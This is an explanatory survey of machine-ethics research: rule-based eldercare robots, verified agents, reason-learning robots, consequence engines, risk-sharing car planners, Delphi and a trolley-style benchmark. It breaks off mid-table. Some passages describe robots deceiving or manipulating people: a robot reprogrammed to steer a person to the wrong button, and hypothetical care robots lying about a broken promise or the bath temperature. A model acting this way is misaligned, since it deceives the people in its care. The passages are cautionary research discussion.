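| What the medicine does | Notify | Accept refusal | Difference | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents some harm | (1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −2) | Notify |
| Gives a little comfort | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 2, −2) | Accept refusal |
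| Gives a large benefit | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 4, −2) | Notify |

In the middle row, notifying fails all three clauses because it is no better on harm, only 2 points better on doing good, and 2 points worse on autonomy. If the robot instead tests accepting the refusal against notifying, accepting passes the third clause, which protects the patient's right to say no when little is at stake.

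A program learned these thresholds from cases, collected by the Andersons, on which ethicists agree. It used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces readable rules. The program starts with a rule so general that it ranks every action above every other, then narrows the rule until it fits all the ethicists' verdicts and none of their opposites. An early test used a similar dilemma, whether a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, with 18 possible cases. The program learned from four of them, each also presented in reverse as an example of a wrong answer. The resulting principle matched the ethicists' consensus on the other 14.

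That is a good result from four examples, but the test was easier because the researchers had already decided which duties mattered and turned each case into numbers. The program only had to find the boundary between a small number of combinations. Fisher and colleagues count the Andersons' work as a training approach because the principle comes from examples. But the designers chose the duties, and the running robot applies a fixed, explicit principle, so the work is also top-down and is probably best described as a hybrid.

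A doctor tells the Nao robot when the medicine is due, the most harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to develop, and the same details for the benefit of taking it. As the hours pass, the robot raises the scores for reminding the patient and then for notifying someone. A missed painkiller might lead to a second reminder at noon and an email to the doctor at three. By 2017 the Andersons had a version that chose among six actions, including recharging, reminding, warning and looking for something useful to do, and scored each on seven duties. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) reported running the method on a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

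The wider list of actions matters because a governor can only veto proposed actions. The Andersons stress that acting well also means bringing about good outcomes. Their robot can fetch a nurse because that is the best thing to do, even if no one has proposed it.

The Andersons' method depends on ethicists agreeing. They think that agreement is likely in the areas where robots will work, and that people agree more readily on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat one another. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons would not let a robot decide for itself. This limit is sensible as long as the robot can tell which cases are in dispute.

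### Proving what a robot will choose

A demonstration covers only the situations someone thought to try. In 2016 Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues published a way to check an agent's ethical choices in every situation its program can represent.

The agent has a belief-desire-intention program, which keeps separate lists of beliefs (what the agent takes to be true), desires (goals) and intentions (plans it has committed to). Every action belongs to a plan and every plan serves a goal, so people can inspect why the agent acted.

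Designers give the agent an ethical policy, which ranks principles by how serious it is to break them. The agent uses the policy when its ordinary plans fail or none of them fits. It obtains new plans, each labelled with the principles that plan would violate, and picks the one whose violations are least serious. Suppose a pilotless aircraft is running out of fuel, and its policy ranks hurting people as worst, then damaging property, then breaking an aviation rule. If it can land in a field full of walkers, on a greenhouse, or on an empty road where the rules forbid landing, it picks the road.

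Model checking tests a program by working through every path it could take. The checker feeds the agent every combination of incoming beliefs from a list that the programmers provide, follows the agent's reasoning in each case, and looks for a violation of a stated property. Here the property is roughly that whenever the agent selects a plan, no other available plan is better under the policy, as far as the agent believes. If the checker finishes without finding a violation, the property holds in all those cases.

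The words "as far as the agent believes" limit what the proof covers. If the cameras miss the walkers, the agent will choose the field and still satisfy the property. The proof also assumes that the plans are labelled correctly and that the list of possible beliefs includes everything relevant. It doesn't check whether the policy ranks the principles properly, so it could succeed even if the aircraft's designers had ranked greenhouses above people.

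Even so, investigators could use the result after a crash to rule out faulty ethical reasoning and look at the sensors, the labels or the policy instead. Fisher and colleagues recommend that some machines, such as driverless cars, carry an "ethical black box" that records their moral decisions for such inquiries. They see verifiability as a clear advantage of explicit rules, since a trained system can only be tested.

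The number of combinations to check doubles with each yes-or-no belief added, so ten beliefs give 1,024 combinations and thirty give more than a billion. Programmers can reduce the number by leaving out beliefs that make no difference to the decision, but they have to identify those beliefs correctly.

### Reasons that a robot can learn

Most recent robots learn much of their behaviour, often by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn the most reward. A designer could also reward good conduct. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University, objects that this leaves moral choices implicit in the reward values. Whether the robot would knock one person into a river to save several others depends on how the penalties and rewards add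 up, and nobody controls that decision directly.

The thesis keeps reinforcement learning for movement and adds a separate module for moral reasoning, building on a framework by Kevin Baum and colleagues. Its test case is a robot delivering a parcel across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot may also knock someone in by bumping into them on the bridge.

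The reasoning follows the work of the philosopher John Horty, who treats a reason as the first half of a default rule, a rule that holds unless something defeats it. The bridge needs two:

- Rule 1: someone is in the water → rescue them.
- Rule 2: someone is on the bridge → do not push them in.

The robot may also rank the rules, for instance by putting rule 1 above rule 2. Suppose both facts are true, and the robot can reach the drowning person in time only by barging past the person on the bridge. The module works out the robot's obligation as follows.

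1. The facts trigger both rules, because someone is in the water and someone is on the bridge.
2. The module adds the fact that the robot can't satisfy both rules here.
3. Rule 1 has priority, and following it would mean breaking rule 2. Rule 1 therefore defeats rule 2.
4. Nothing defeats rule 1, so it is binding, and the robot has an obligation to attempt the rescue.

Rule 2 remains in the rule set but creates no obligation in this case, which avoids the contradiction that arises in standard deontic logic. The same approach would let the care robot leave the frightened resident to respond to the alarm. If the person on the bridge stands aside, the conflict disappears and both rules apply. If the rules aren't ranked, either could take precedence, and the robot picks one at random so that it doesn't stand still while someone drowns.

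An obligation then has to control the robot's movement. For a prohibition such as rule 2, the module uses a shield, a filter that removes every action too likely to break the rule. The robot chooses freely among the remaining actions, so it can continue its delivery. For a goal such as rescue, a neural network trained only for that goal takes over from the delivery program. The module detects a conflict when this network selects an action that the shield would remove.

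Dargasz explains why a shield would not be enough by itself. If people who fall in can't climb out but don't drown, the robot ought to pull them out eventually, yet leaving them a little longer never breaks the rule. A shield only removes forbidden steps, so it would let the robot go on delivering parcels forever.

The robot starts with no moral rules and learns them from corrections by a "moral judge", which in practice could be a group of people affected by the robot. Suppose it has already learned rule 2 and is waiting politely behind someone on the bridge while another person drowns. The judge tells the robot it should have attempted a rescue because someone was in the water. The module then adds rule 1 to its list and ranks it above rule 2, the rule the robot had been following. The judge needs to be consistent, because two opposite corrections would rank each rule above the other.

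In simulated bridge worlds, the robot learned its reasons from such corrections and acted on the obligations it derived. Dargasz also compared it with a robot that learned from moral rewards, and tried versions with random events and a larger map. The results supported the design but exposed limitations. The judge was a program applying rules Dargasz had written, so the experiments show that the robot can recover rules somebody already has. Human judges who disagree, or who can't say exactly which fact bothered them, would be a harder test.

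The ranking is also cruder than the judgement it replaces. Most people would want to know how likely the person on the bridge is to fall, and whether there is still time to rescue them as well. The robot's ranking stays the same whatever the odds, and Dargasz acknowledges that neglecting consequences and probabilities is a problem. Horty's theory includes a version in which reasons can change the ranking, but the thesis uses a fixed ranking.

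### What explicit rules gain and lose

All these systems let people find out why a robot acted as it did. Arkin's governor reports the prohibition that blocked an attack, and an engineer can trace each clause of the Andersons' principle back to the cases that produced it. If the reason is bad, somebody can change that rule without retraining the whole robot. Developers of robots controlled by language models now sometimes write the rules in ordinary language, which is much easier, but they can't then prove that the robot will follow them.

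The systems also share a weakness, which is that they cannot apply a rule until something has described the situation in the rule's terms. Narayanan describes a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a lorry's trailer from the bright sky and did not brake. A rule against hitting lorries would not have helped, because the software had not recognised the lorry.

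Better sensors can help a robot detect lorries, but they help less with a term like "dignity", which no instrument measures. Arkin told Weng that the hard part of the Parkinson's work was recognising when someone's dignity was under threat, which his group tried to do by modelling shame, embarrassment and empathy. The Andersons leave much of the work of turning moral terms into data to the doctor, who enters the likely harm. This is reasonable for a pill with known effects, but a doctor can't enter the likely harm of everything that might happen in a corridor.

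The other difficulty is cases that nobody foresaw. Arkin's governor handles these well by blocking any attack that no rule requires, since holding fire is usually the safer mistake for an armed robot. A care robot has no equivalent safe default, because doing nothing can leave someone on the floor. The Andersons' principle can handle new combinations of scores, but if nobody has included privacy among the duties, the robot will treat two cases that differ only in privacy as identical. The Andersons can add a duty once someone notices the gap. Fisher and colleagues concluded that there was no complete formalisation of common-sense morality, and some philosophers argue that there never could be one.

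For the resident who wants a very hot bath, a governor would block any water above 44 °C. This would protect her feet, but the governor would not look for alternatives such as heating the room or asking the nurse. The Andersons' robot could choose a 43 °C bath in a warm room if somebody had listed that as an action and scored it. Otherwise, it would compare running the hot bath with refusing it, and with the scores from the medicine example, it would refuse. Dennis and Fisher's method could prove that the robot never picks the hot bath while it believes that she can't feel heat, but her notes list "diabetes", and the robot would need some way to infer that belief from the word. Dargasz's robot could learn that nerve damage is a reason for cooler water and that this reason outranks her request. It would learn this only by being corrected after getting a bath wrong, so its teachers would need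 to simulate the first bath.

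## Can a robot choose by predicting harm?

A robot that could simulate a bath before running it could learn that the water would be too hot without scalding anyone. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, has built small robots on this principle. They use a consequence engine, a module that simulates the results of each possible action and scores them before the robot acts. Unlike Arkin's governor, which starts from a list of prohibitions, a consequence engine starts by predicting how each action will affect people.

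In Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), Winfield recalls writing two years earlier that robots cannot be ethical. He had since come to believe that engineers could make a robot that was "at least minimally ethical".

### How the consequence engine works

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) explains the design using the example of a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground.

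1. A tracking system gives the engine the positions and headings of the robot and the person.
2. The engine simulates one possible action for the next ten seconds, assuming that the person keeps going in a straight line at the same speed.
3. It scores the danger to each of them: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for falling into the hole.
4. It does the same for every other action.
5. It compares the person's scores. If they are the same whatever the robot does, the engine passes on the actions that are safe for the robot. If they differ, it passes on only those that are least dangerous for the person, even if they put the robot at risk.

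| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

Here the engine outputs "ahead right", and the robot bumps into the person to keep her out of the hole. A simple rule against colliding with people would have forbidden this. The result resembles Asimov's First Law, including its clause about inaction. Unlike the law, the engine includes a test of harm that software can run, though the test covers only collisions and falls.

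The engine works alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which makes the final choice. In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures*, Winfield stresses that the engine's role is to rule out actions. When only one action remains, as in this example, the engine has effectively determined what the robot will do.

### Keeping other robots out of a hole

Winfield's group tested the consequence engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in a 220 by 180 cm arena. The hole was virtual and 60 cm square. Robot A ran the engine and had the hole's location. Robot H, which stood in for a person, could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, and the group sent it straight toward it. A could save H only by driving into its path, which would trigger H's obstacle avoidance and make it turn away.

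In every run where A was alone in the arena, it reached its destination without entering the hole. When H was moving towards the hole, A left its route, headed H off every time, and then carried on to its destination.

The group then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole, and ran the trial 33 times. In *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield reports that A saved both robots in 3 runs, one robot in 16 runs and neither in 14 runs. It therefore saved at least one in about 58% of runs, although it clearly had time to save one.

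In videos of the failures, A set off towards one robot, detected the danger to the other, turned, and lost so much time that it reached neither. The scores did not favour either H or H2, and the engine kept no memory of its last decision, starting again from the current positions every half-second. This had helped when there was one robot to save, because each fresh start corrected errors in the last prediction, but with two it allowed the choice to flip back and forth. A did better when chance differences in the robots' starting positions and times broke the tie, as it sometimes detected one danger early enough to deal with it first.

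Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule should rest on ethics, not engineering. That is a good reason not to let engineers decide whether a robot saves children before adults, but a weaker one here. H and H2 did not differ in any way that mattered, and few ethicists would object to tossing a coin if the alternative was losing both. Dargasz's delivery robot picks at random between unranked rules for the same reason.

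### What later versions changed

The 2014 robot applied the five steps less neatly, adding up weighted scores for danger and for progress towards its destination and taking the action with the highest total. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) replaced the sum with a strict order of priority. Its engine first keeps only the actions that are best for humans, then narrows those down to the ones best for the robot. The controller picks whichever remaining action brings the robot closest to its destination, so progress cannot make up for danger to a person.

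They also checked the new engine formally, in a simulated world of 25 squares where two people might step towards a hole at any moment. They proved that if the robot believed a person was in danger and had a safe path to them, that person would not fall in. They could not prove that nobody would ever fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. The proof also leaves the two-person dilemma unsettled, because the robot never had to choose which person to save. Whenever both people were in danger at once, the hole happened to block the way to one of them.

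Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to Nao, the humanoid that the Andersons had also used. Their robot predicted the other robot's destination from the direction of its gaze, and considered at most five destinations instead of about 30. It changed course only if the best option scored at least 0.2 more than the next best, which prevented needless switching.

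In four experiments, this robot avoided a dangerous spot when it had no orders, went there when ordered to, blocked a "person" who was walking towards the danger, and delayed obeying an order until it had blocked the "person". Only one person was at risk each time, so the experiments do not show whether the 0.2 margin stops the robot from dithering. The margin might even cause a different failure, because two equally good rescues would never differ by 0.2 and the robot could carry on with what it was doing.

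Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, kept the simulator but put the ethical reasoning in a separate layer that people can inspect and formally check. They also wanted this layer to request more options when none of the existing ones was good enough. An engine that can only score the actions it receives cannot propose a new one, such as heating the bathroom.

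### Sharing out risk on the road

A car seldom faces a stark choice, but its position on the road constantly shifts small risks from one person to another. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of an automated car travelling between a lorry and a cyclist. Moving closer to the cyclist puts the cyclist in more danger, while moving closer to the lorry puts the car's passengers in more danger.

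Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out to share such risks fairly. They define the risk to a road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the harm:

R = p × H

H runs from 0, for a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, for the greatest possible harm. The estimate is based on American crash records and uses the speeds and masses of the two parties and the angle and place of impact. Mass matters because the lighter party's speed changes more. If a 1,500 kg car hit a cyclist who weighed 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist would undergo 1,500/1,590, or about 94%, of the combined change in speed. The estimate ignores age and sex, although surveys such as the Moral Machine have asked the public whom a car should spare.

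The planner generates many possible paths and sets aside any that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless it has no alternative. It scores the remaining paths, follows the one with the lowest cost for a single time step, and starts again. The risk part of the cost is:

J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

- J_B is total risk. The planner adds up everyone's risk and divides by the number of road users.
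- J_E is inequality, the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
- J_M is the worst case, the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off. The planner raises this harm to a power γ, which is at least 1, to make up for ignoring probability.
- J_R is responsibility. If someone creates a danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule, the planner deducts part of that person's risk from the total, but never all of it.

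Each weight w determines how much a principle counts. In normal driving, the planner also adds penalties for discomfort and lost time.

### Two manoeuvres and three road users

Suppose the car between the lorry and the cyclist must move one way or the other. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| | Move towards the cyclist | Move towards the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 2% × 0.80 = 0.016 | 0 |
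| Passenger's risk | 2% × 0.05 = 0.001 | 5% × 0.40 = 0.020 |
| Lorry driver's risk | 0 | 5% × 0.02 = 0.001 |
| Total risk, J_B | 0.017 ÷ 3 = 0.0057 | 0.021 ÷ 3 = 0.0070 |
| Inequality, J_E | 0.032 ÷ 3 = 0.0107 | 0.040 ÷ 3 = 0.0133 |
| Worst harm, before applying γ | 0.80 | 0.40 |

A robot that minimises total risk would move towards the cyclist, because a collision there is less likely. Minimising inequality leads to the same choice in this case. A robot that minimises the worst possible injury would move towards the lorry, because the worst injury on that side is half as severe.

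With every weight set to 1, the exponent γ determines who faces the danger, though it looks like a technical setting. If γ is 20, the worst-case term is about 0.0115 on the cyclist's side and almost zero on the lorry's. The costs are then 0.0279 and 0.0203, so the car moves towards the lorry. If γ is 30, the term on the cyclist's side shrinks to 0.0012, the costs become 0.0176 and 0.0203, and the car moves towards the cyclist.

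Responsibility could change the costs again. If the cyclist had ignored a red light and the planner deducted half of the cyclist's risk, J_B on that side would fall from 0.0057 to 0.0030. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that blame is harder to judge than this example suggests. A pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or may be running from an attacker.

### What the simulations found

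The Munich group ran their planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, weighting the principles equally. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk, and with a standard planner that did not account for risk. They left out responsibility because the other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

Since most risks were close to zero, the group looked at the 100 highest for each type of road user. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone. The car's own risk was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but the risk to others was much lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, who still faced more risk than people in cars because a crash does them more harm.

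The crashes that occurred in the simulation give less support, because harm to road users outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They may be right, but crash harm is the more independent test, since the first comparison used the same risk estimate that the planner was designed to reduce.

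In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A car overtaking in another driver's blind spot may predict, with good reason, that there will be no collision, but the other driver can't predict what the car will do. Their planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other road users are about the car's movements.

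The researchers tested the planner in 683 scenarios. When it balanced everyone's risk, the car accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than a selfish car did, and the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. A purely altruistic car did worse overall, because it put its own passengers in much more danger without consistently making others safer than the balanced car did. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and those drivers did not react to the car, so the percentages may not hold in real traffic.

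### How far ahead, and how surely

A robot that chooses by simulating its actions doesn't count harm that would happen after the simulation ends. Winfield's simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so every half-second it could simulate about 300 seconds, enough to look ten seconds ahead for 30 actions. Looking a minute ahead would have limited it to five actions. Faster computers can ease this trade-off, but small errors in a forecast grow as it reaches further ahead.

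The straight-line assumption was adequate for e-pucks, but people in a care home stop and turn back, and they also react to the robot. Robot A's rescues depended on H turning away from it, whereas a person might step round the robot and into the hole. A planner cannot deal with this uncertainty by refusing all risk, because the robot would never move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

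### Wrongs that do no measurable harm

Simulation is much better at predicting collisions than at predicting other ways of wronging people. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) argue that it is not effective for establishing risks to free will and autonomy, and doubt that it could identify risks to privacy in small groups, such as a family and its health workers. A simulator could also predict that a resident will be undressed with the door open but miss the indignity, because nobody is physically hurt.

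Some wrongs may have no bad results for a robot to predict. Suppose a care robot promises to sit with a resident all night, leaves as soon as she falls asleep, and tells her in the morning that it stayed. She slept well and is pleased. Everything the simulator could have forecast about her is good, but the robot has broken a promise and lied about it.

Engineers could give promises and lies their own scores. Vanderelst and Winfield did something similar with orders in 2017, when they scored an obeyed order as +1 for the person and a disobeyed one as −1. The simulation could predict whether the robot would carry out the order, but the programmers decided how much obedience counted, and so in effect added a duty to obey. A penalty for lying would likewise be a moral rule with a number attached, and somebody would have to decide how bad a lie is compared with a physical injury.

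### Who sets the weights?

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a future social consensus, and suggest that countries or even individuals might want different values. Geisslinger later used a survey to obtain weights. The simulations used equal weights only as an example. Equal weights are not neutral, because they give the same importance to principles that a voter or a philosopher might rank very differently, and because the terms differ greatly in size, as the lorry example shows. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, critics have also objected that some of the principles can directly oppose each other.

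*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) showed that a robot with equally good predictions can help or harm a person, depending on how it scores the results. The robot could predict which of two buttons a "person" was about to press, and it had information on which one carried a reward. When it scored actions by the person's result, it pointed out the right button. When one line of code was changed so that it scored its own result, it took the reward for itself. When a minus sign was put in front of the person's score, it steered the person towards the wrong button.

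A single total can also improve while some people are put in more danger. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns that a system designed to minimise crashes may do so by shifting danger from people in cars to people outside them. He argues that in a crash scenario a car should brake by default and not swerve. This would avoid some of the weighing of harms, because a car that brakes in its lane is less likely to endanger somebody new. Braking by default is still a moral choice, but regulators can state the rule in a sentence and test it on a track.

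### Prediction under other moral theories

Choosing actions by their results is the central idea of consequentialism, which many philosophers reject as a complete account of morality. In defence of such robots, Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, quote a moral philosopher who replies that any plausible moral theory has to give some weight to consequences, even if other things matter too. On this view, a robot that predicts harm attends to "one kind of moral consideration", which does not mean that it chooses the right action all things considered.

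This reply is sound, and the rule-based systems support it. Arkin's governor has to estimate damage to bystanders before allowing an attack, and the Andersons' robot has to predict the effects of a missed pill. Even a duty to keep promises requires some forecasting, because a robot must be able to predict that a detour will make it late if it is to keep its word. But the reply justifies only the use of a simulator, not adding everything up in one score. A designer could instead evaluate the predictions against a set of duties, as the later Bristol work began to do.

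In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield argues that consequentialist ethics is much easier to build into a robot than duties or virtues, because software can estimate consequences. This is true of physical dangers such as a hole in the floor. But when a resident's dignity is at stake, programming a duty to knock before entering her room may be easier than predicting how she will feel if the robot doesn't.

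### Simulating the hot bath

A consequence engine could compare the very hot bath the resident wants with a 43 °C bath in a heated room, a refusal, and a call to the nurse. It could rank the cooler bath above a refusal because refusing would leave her cold and aching.

The robot would have to predict the harm to this particular bather. A model of a typical adult would predict that she pulls her foot out as soon as the water hurts, so it would rate the hot bath as a minor discomfort. Winfield and colleagues point out that frailty raises a person's risk and that a nurse's presence changes the situation. The robot would also need to model her nerve damage and simulate the whole bath instead of the next ten seconds.

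Her consent is harder to include. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a robot in someone's home might check that a smoker knows the dangers and then let them smoke. A robot that treated the bath this way would explain that she can't feel heat in her feet, and her answer would affect what it did next. An engine that scored only physical harm would ignore her answer. It would also have no basis for rejecting a plan to run the bath at 43 °C and tell her it was 48 °C, because she would be warm, unburned and satisfied, and the lie would score at least as well as the truth.

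## Can a machine learn moral judgement from people?

Somebody has to decide how bad a lie and a burn are before a consequence engine can weigh one against the other. Engineers who take the bottom-up approach leave that decision to a large number of people by training a machine to predict how people would judge each case.

John Rawls, whose concern for the worst-off influenced the Munich car planner, outlined a similar procedure in 1951. He suggested asking many people to judge many moral situations and looking for common patterns in their answers. Rawls never tried it, and the technology of the time would not have allowed it on a large scale. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online, a language model that came close to what he had described. Visitors could type in a situation and get a moral verdict on it.

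### The Commonsense Norm Bank

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the first paper on Delphi, the judgements came from existing datasets and were made by crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks. One dataset, Social Chemistry, supplied about 1.5 million. Others added short stories, clear-cut cases and offensive social media posts. The posts were meant to teach Delphi to object to prejudice.

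Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describe the training.

1. They started with a version of T5, a Google language model, that had already learned to answer common-sense questions. Moral verdicts often depend on such knowledge. For example, nobody can see what is wrong with asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin without knowing about live wires.
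2. They turned the judgements into questions and answers. About 1.2 million described a situation, which Delphi had to label as good, bad or a matter of discretion, adding a short phrase such as "it's rude". Another 478,000 were statements to agree or disagree with. Many came in opposite pairs, so that "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" also appeared with "rude" in place of "kind".
3. They added contexts and intentions to many of the actions, so that Delphi learned from "speaking loudly in a library" as well as from "speaking".
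4. They trained the model for about three days to reproduce the crowdworkers' answers.

The contexts in the training examples mattered more than the number of examples. A model trained on a mixture of simple and detailed situations reached 89.7% accuracy, while a model trained on seven times as many examples, all of them simple situations, reached 87.1%.

The finished Delphi system agreed with crowdworkers on 92.8% of cases kept out of its training data. GPT-3, a general-purpose model of the time, scored 60.2%, or 82.8% when its prompt included worked examples. GPT-4 later scored 79.5% without examples. Delphi could also adjust its answers to context. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

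The 92.8% score measures how well Delphi predicts the opinions of people like those who supplied its data, most of them educated, white Americans. It can't show that those opinions are right. The held-out cases also came from the same datasets as the training cases, so a subject missing from the training cases was probably missing from the held-out cases too.

### What the public found

Visitors to the website soon tried subjects that the datasets had missed. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or even $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Other users easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Within days the institute added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards it required visitors to tick three boxes accepting terms and conditions before asking a question.

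Delphi also had trouble with justified law-breaking. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers' view that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. An emergency might, just as the need to feed hungry children might excuse a theft. A system trained on examples has to learn the difference between a hurry and an emergency from whatever cases are in its data.

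Jiang and colleagues later measured Delphi's prejudice by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to produce sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any disagreement by Delphi as bias and found it in 1.3% of cases, most often for poor or homeless people and for people from regions in conflict. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the figure fell to 0.2%. Delphi had apparently learned both how people treat the poor and how they think the poor should be treated, and one word in the question could determine which one its answer reflected.

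### Averaged opinion and ethics

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *A word on machine ethics*, objected to the project itself as well as to its errors. In their view, Delphi averages the opinions of crowdworkers and presents the result as ethics. A survey can show that most people in a sample disapprove of something, but Delphi's answer, "it's wrong", states this as a moral verdict and leaves out the sample and the people who disagreed. More data would not fix this, because even a perfect prediction of majority opinion would still be a prediction of opinion. Talat and colleagues wanted machine ethics to focus on present and near-future uses of technology, and on transparency, democratic values and accountability.

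In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that they meant Delphi to describe the judgements of particular people, and that they released the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its contents. They call Delphi an experiment and say it is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. They also defend learning from examples, arguing that researchers who write rules have to rely much more on their own values. They answer critics who think moral disagreement makes the effort pointless by citing research in law, anthropology and psychology that has found wide areas of agreement.

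Delphi's developers accept that a crowd's prejudices end up in the model. They follow Rawls's later view that ethical theory must "work from both ends", using principles and judgements to correct each other. One of the two ways they tried to do this was Delphi+. They took about 78,000 queries from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, had crowdworkers correct the bad answers, and retrained the model. Its rate of disagreement with human rights fell from 1.3% to 0.7%.

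The other system, Delphi-Hybrid, breaks an event such as "mass genocide for the greater good" into parts. It collects Delphi's verdict on each part, adds verdicts based on ten written principles such as "do not kill", and searches for the overall verdict that best resolves the contradictions. It did 3.7% better than Delphi on trick questions from the website and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank.

The reply answers the charge that Delphi's makers claimed moral authority for it, but is less convincing about what gives a correction its authority. The ten principles come from one philosopher, Bernard Gert, and choosing them was the kind of value judgement that learning from examples was supposed to minimise. Delphi could avoid the rest of the objection by reporting how many people in a named group would disapprove, but a robot would still need a way to decide what to do with that number.

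### Subtracting a moral penalty

Engineers can use a learned judgement to steer a robot during reinforcement learning. They subtract a penalty from its reward for actions that people would condemn:

R_S = R_E − λC

R_E is the reward for the task, C is the moral cost, and λ is the weight given to the moral cost. The figures below are made-up values for the example of the care robot whose resident wants a very hot bath.

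| Action | Task reward | Moral cost | Total if λ = 2 | Total if λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the very hot bath | 10 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Run a 43 °C bath | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Refuse any bath | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1 |

The robot learns to run the dangerous bath whenever λ is below 3, even if its moral judgement of that bath is perfect. Dargasz saw this weakness in moral rewards.

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested penalties for immoral actions in Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games in which annotators had marked the good and bad actions. A language model trained on people's moral judgements assessed each action available to the agent playing the game, and the researchers lowered the value of any action it rated as clearly immoral. The agents did less harm and lost little of their score. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi has also steered agents away from harmful actions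 in a text game. A learned judgement can therefore change what an agent does, but the task is easier in these games because they describe every situation in words.

### Ranked norms in MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, tests whether agents can learn to respect several norms of different importance. It has 98 small grid worlds based on variations of the trolley problem. In them, a robot has to reach a goal while runaway trolleys approach people, animals or other robots. The robot can walk, wait, pull levers and push bystanders. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal, and loses one point per step and 100 if a trolley hits it.

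The moral score is separate. Designers arrange norms in a "morality chain", from most to least important, and the robot's conduct gets a mark between 0 and 1 on each. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. Each higher norm has a weight of

(sum of all lower weights + 1) ÷ β

where β is the smallest difference in marks that should matter. If β is 0.01, two norms have weights of 200 and 1, and a third norm above them would have a weight of 20,200. A small improvement on a higher norm therefore outweighs everything below it. The overall score is the weighted average of the marks.

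In one world, five people die if the robot does nothing. It can instead pull a lever so that three die, or push one person to their death to save the five. The formula gives each option these scores under the two possible rankings.

| Option | "Do no direct personal harm" ranked first | "Minimise deaths" ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 0.997 | 0.403 |
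| Push one person | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The scores follow the designer's ranking, as intended. But in the first column, two extra deaths change the score by only 0.002, so a score can be close to 1 despite a serious failure on a lower-ranked norm.

Rosen and colleagues compared five agents. One acted at random and one learned only from the task reward. A third subtracted the moral cost from its reward, as in the formula for R_S. The last two, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, tried in different ways to keep the moral cost under a limit. This selection shows their average scores.

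| World and ranking | Random | Task reward only | Cost subtracted | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic lever, minimise harm | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.935 | 0.024 | 0.890 |
| Seven-way switch, minimise harm | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.786 | 0.042 | 0.470 |
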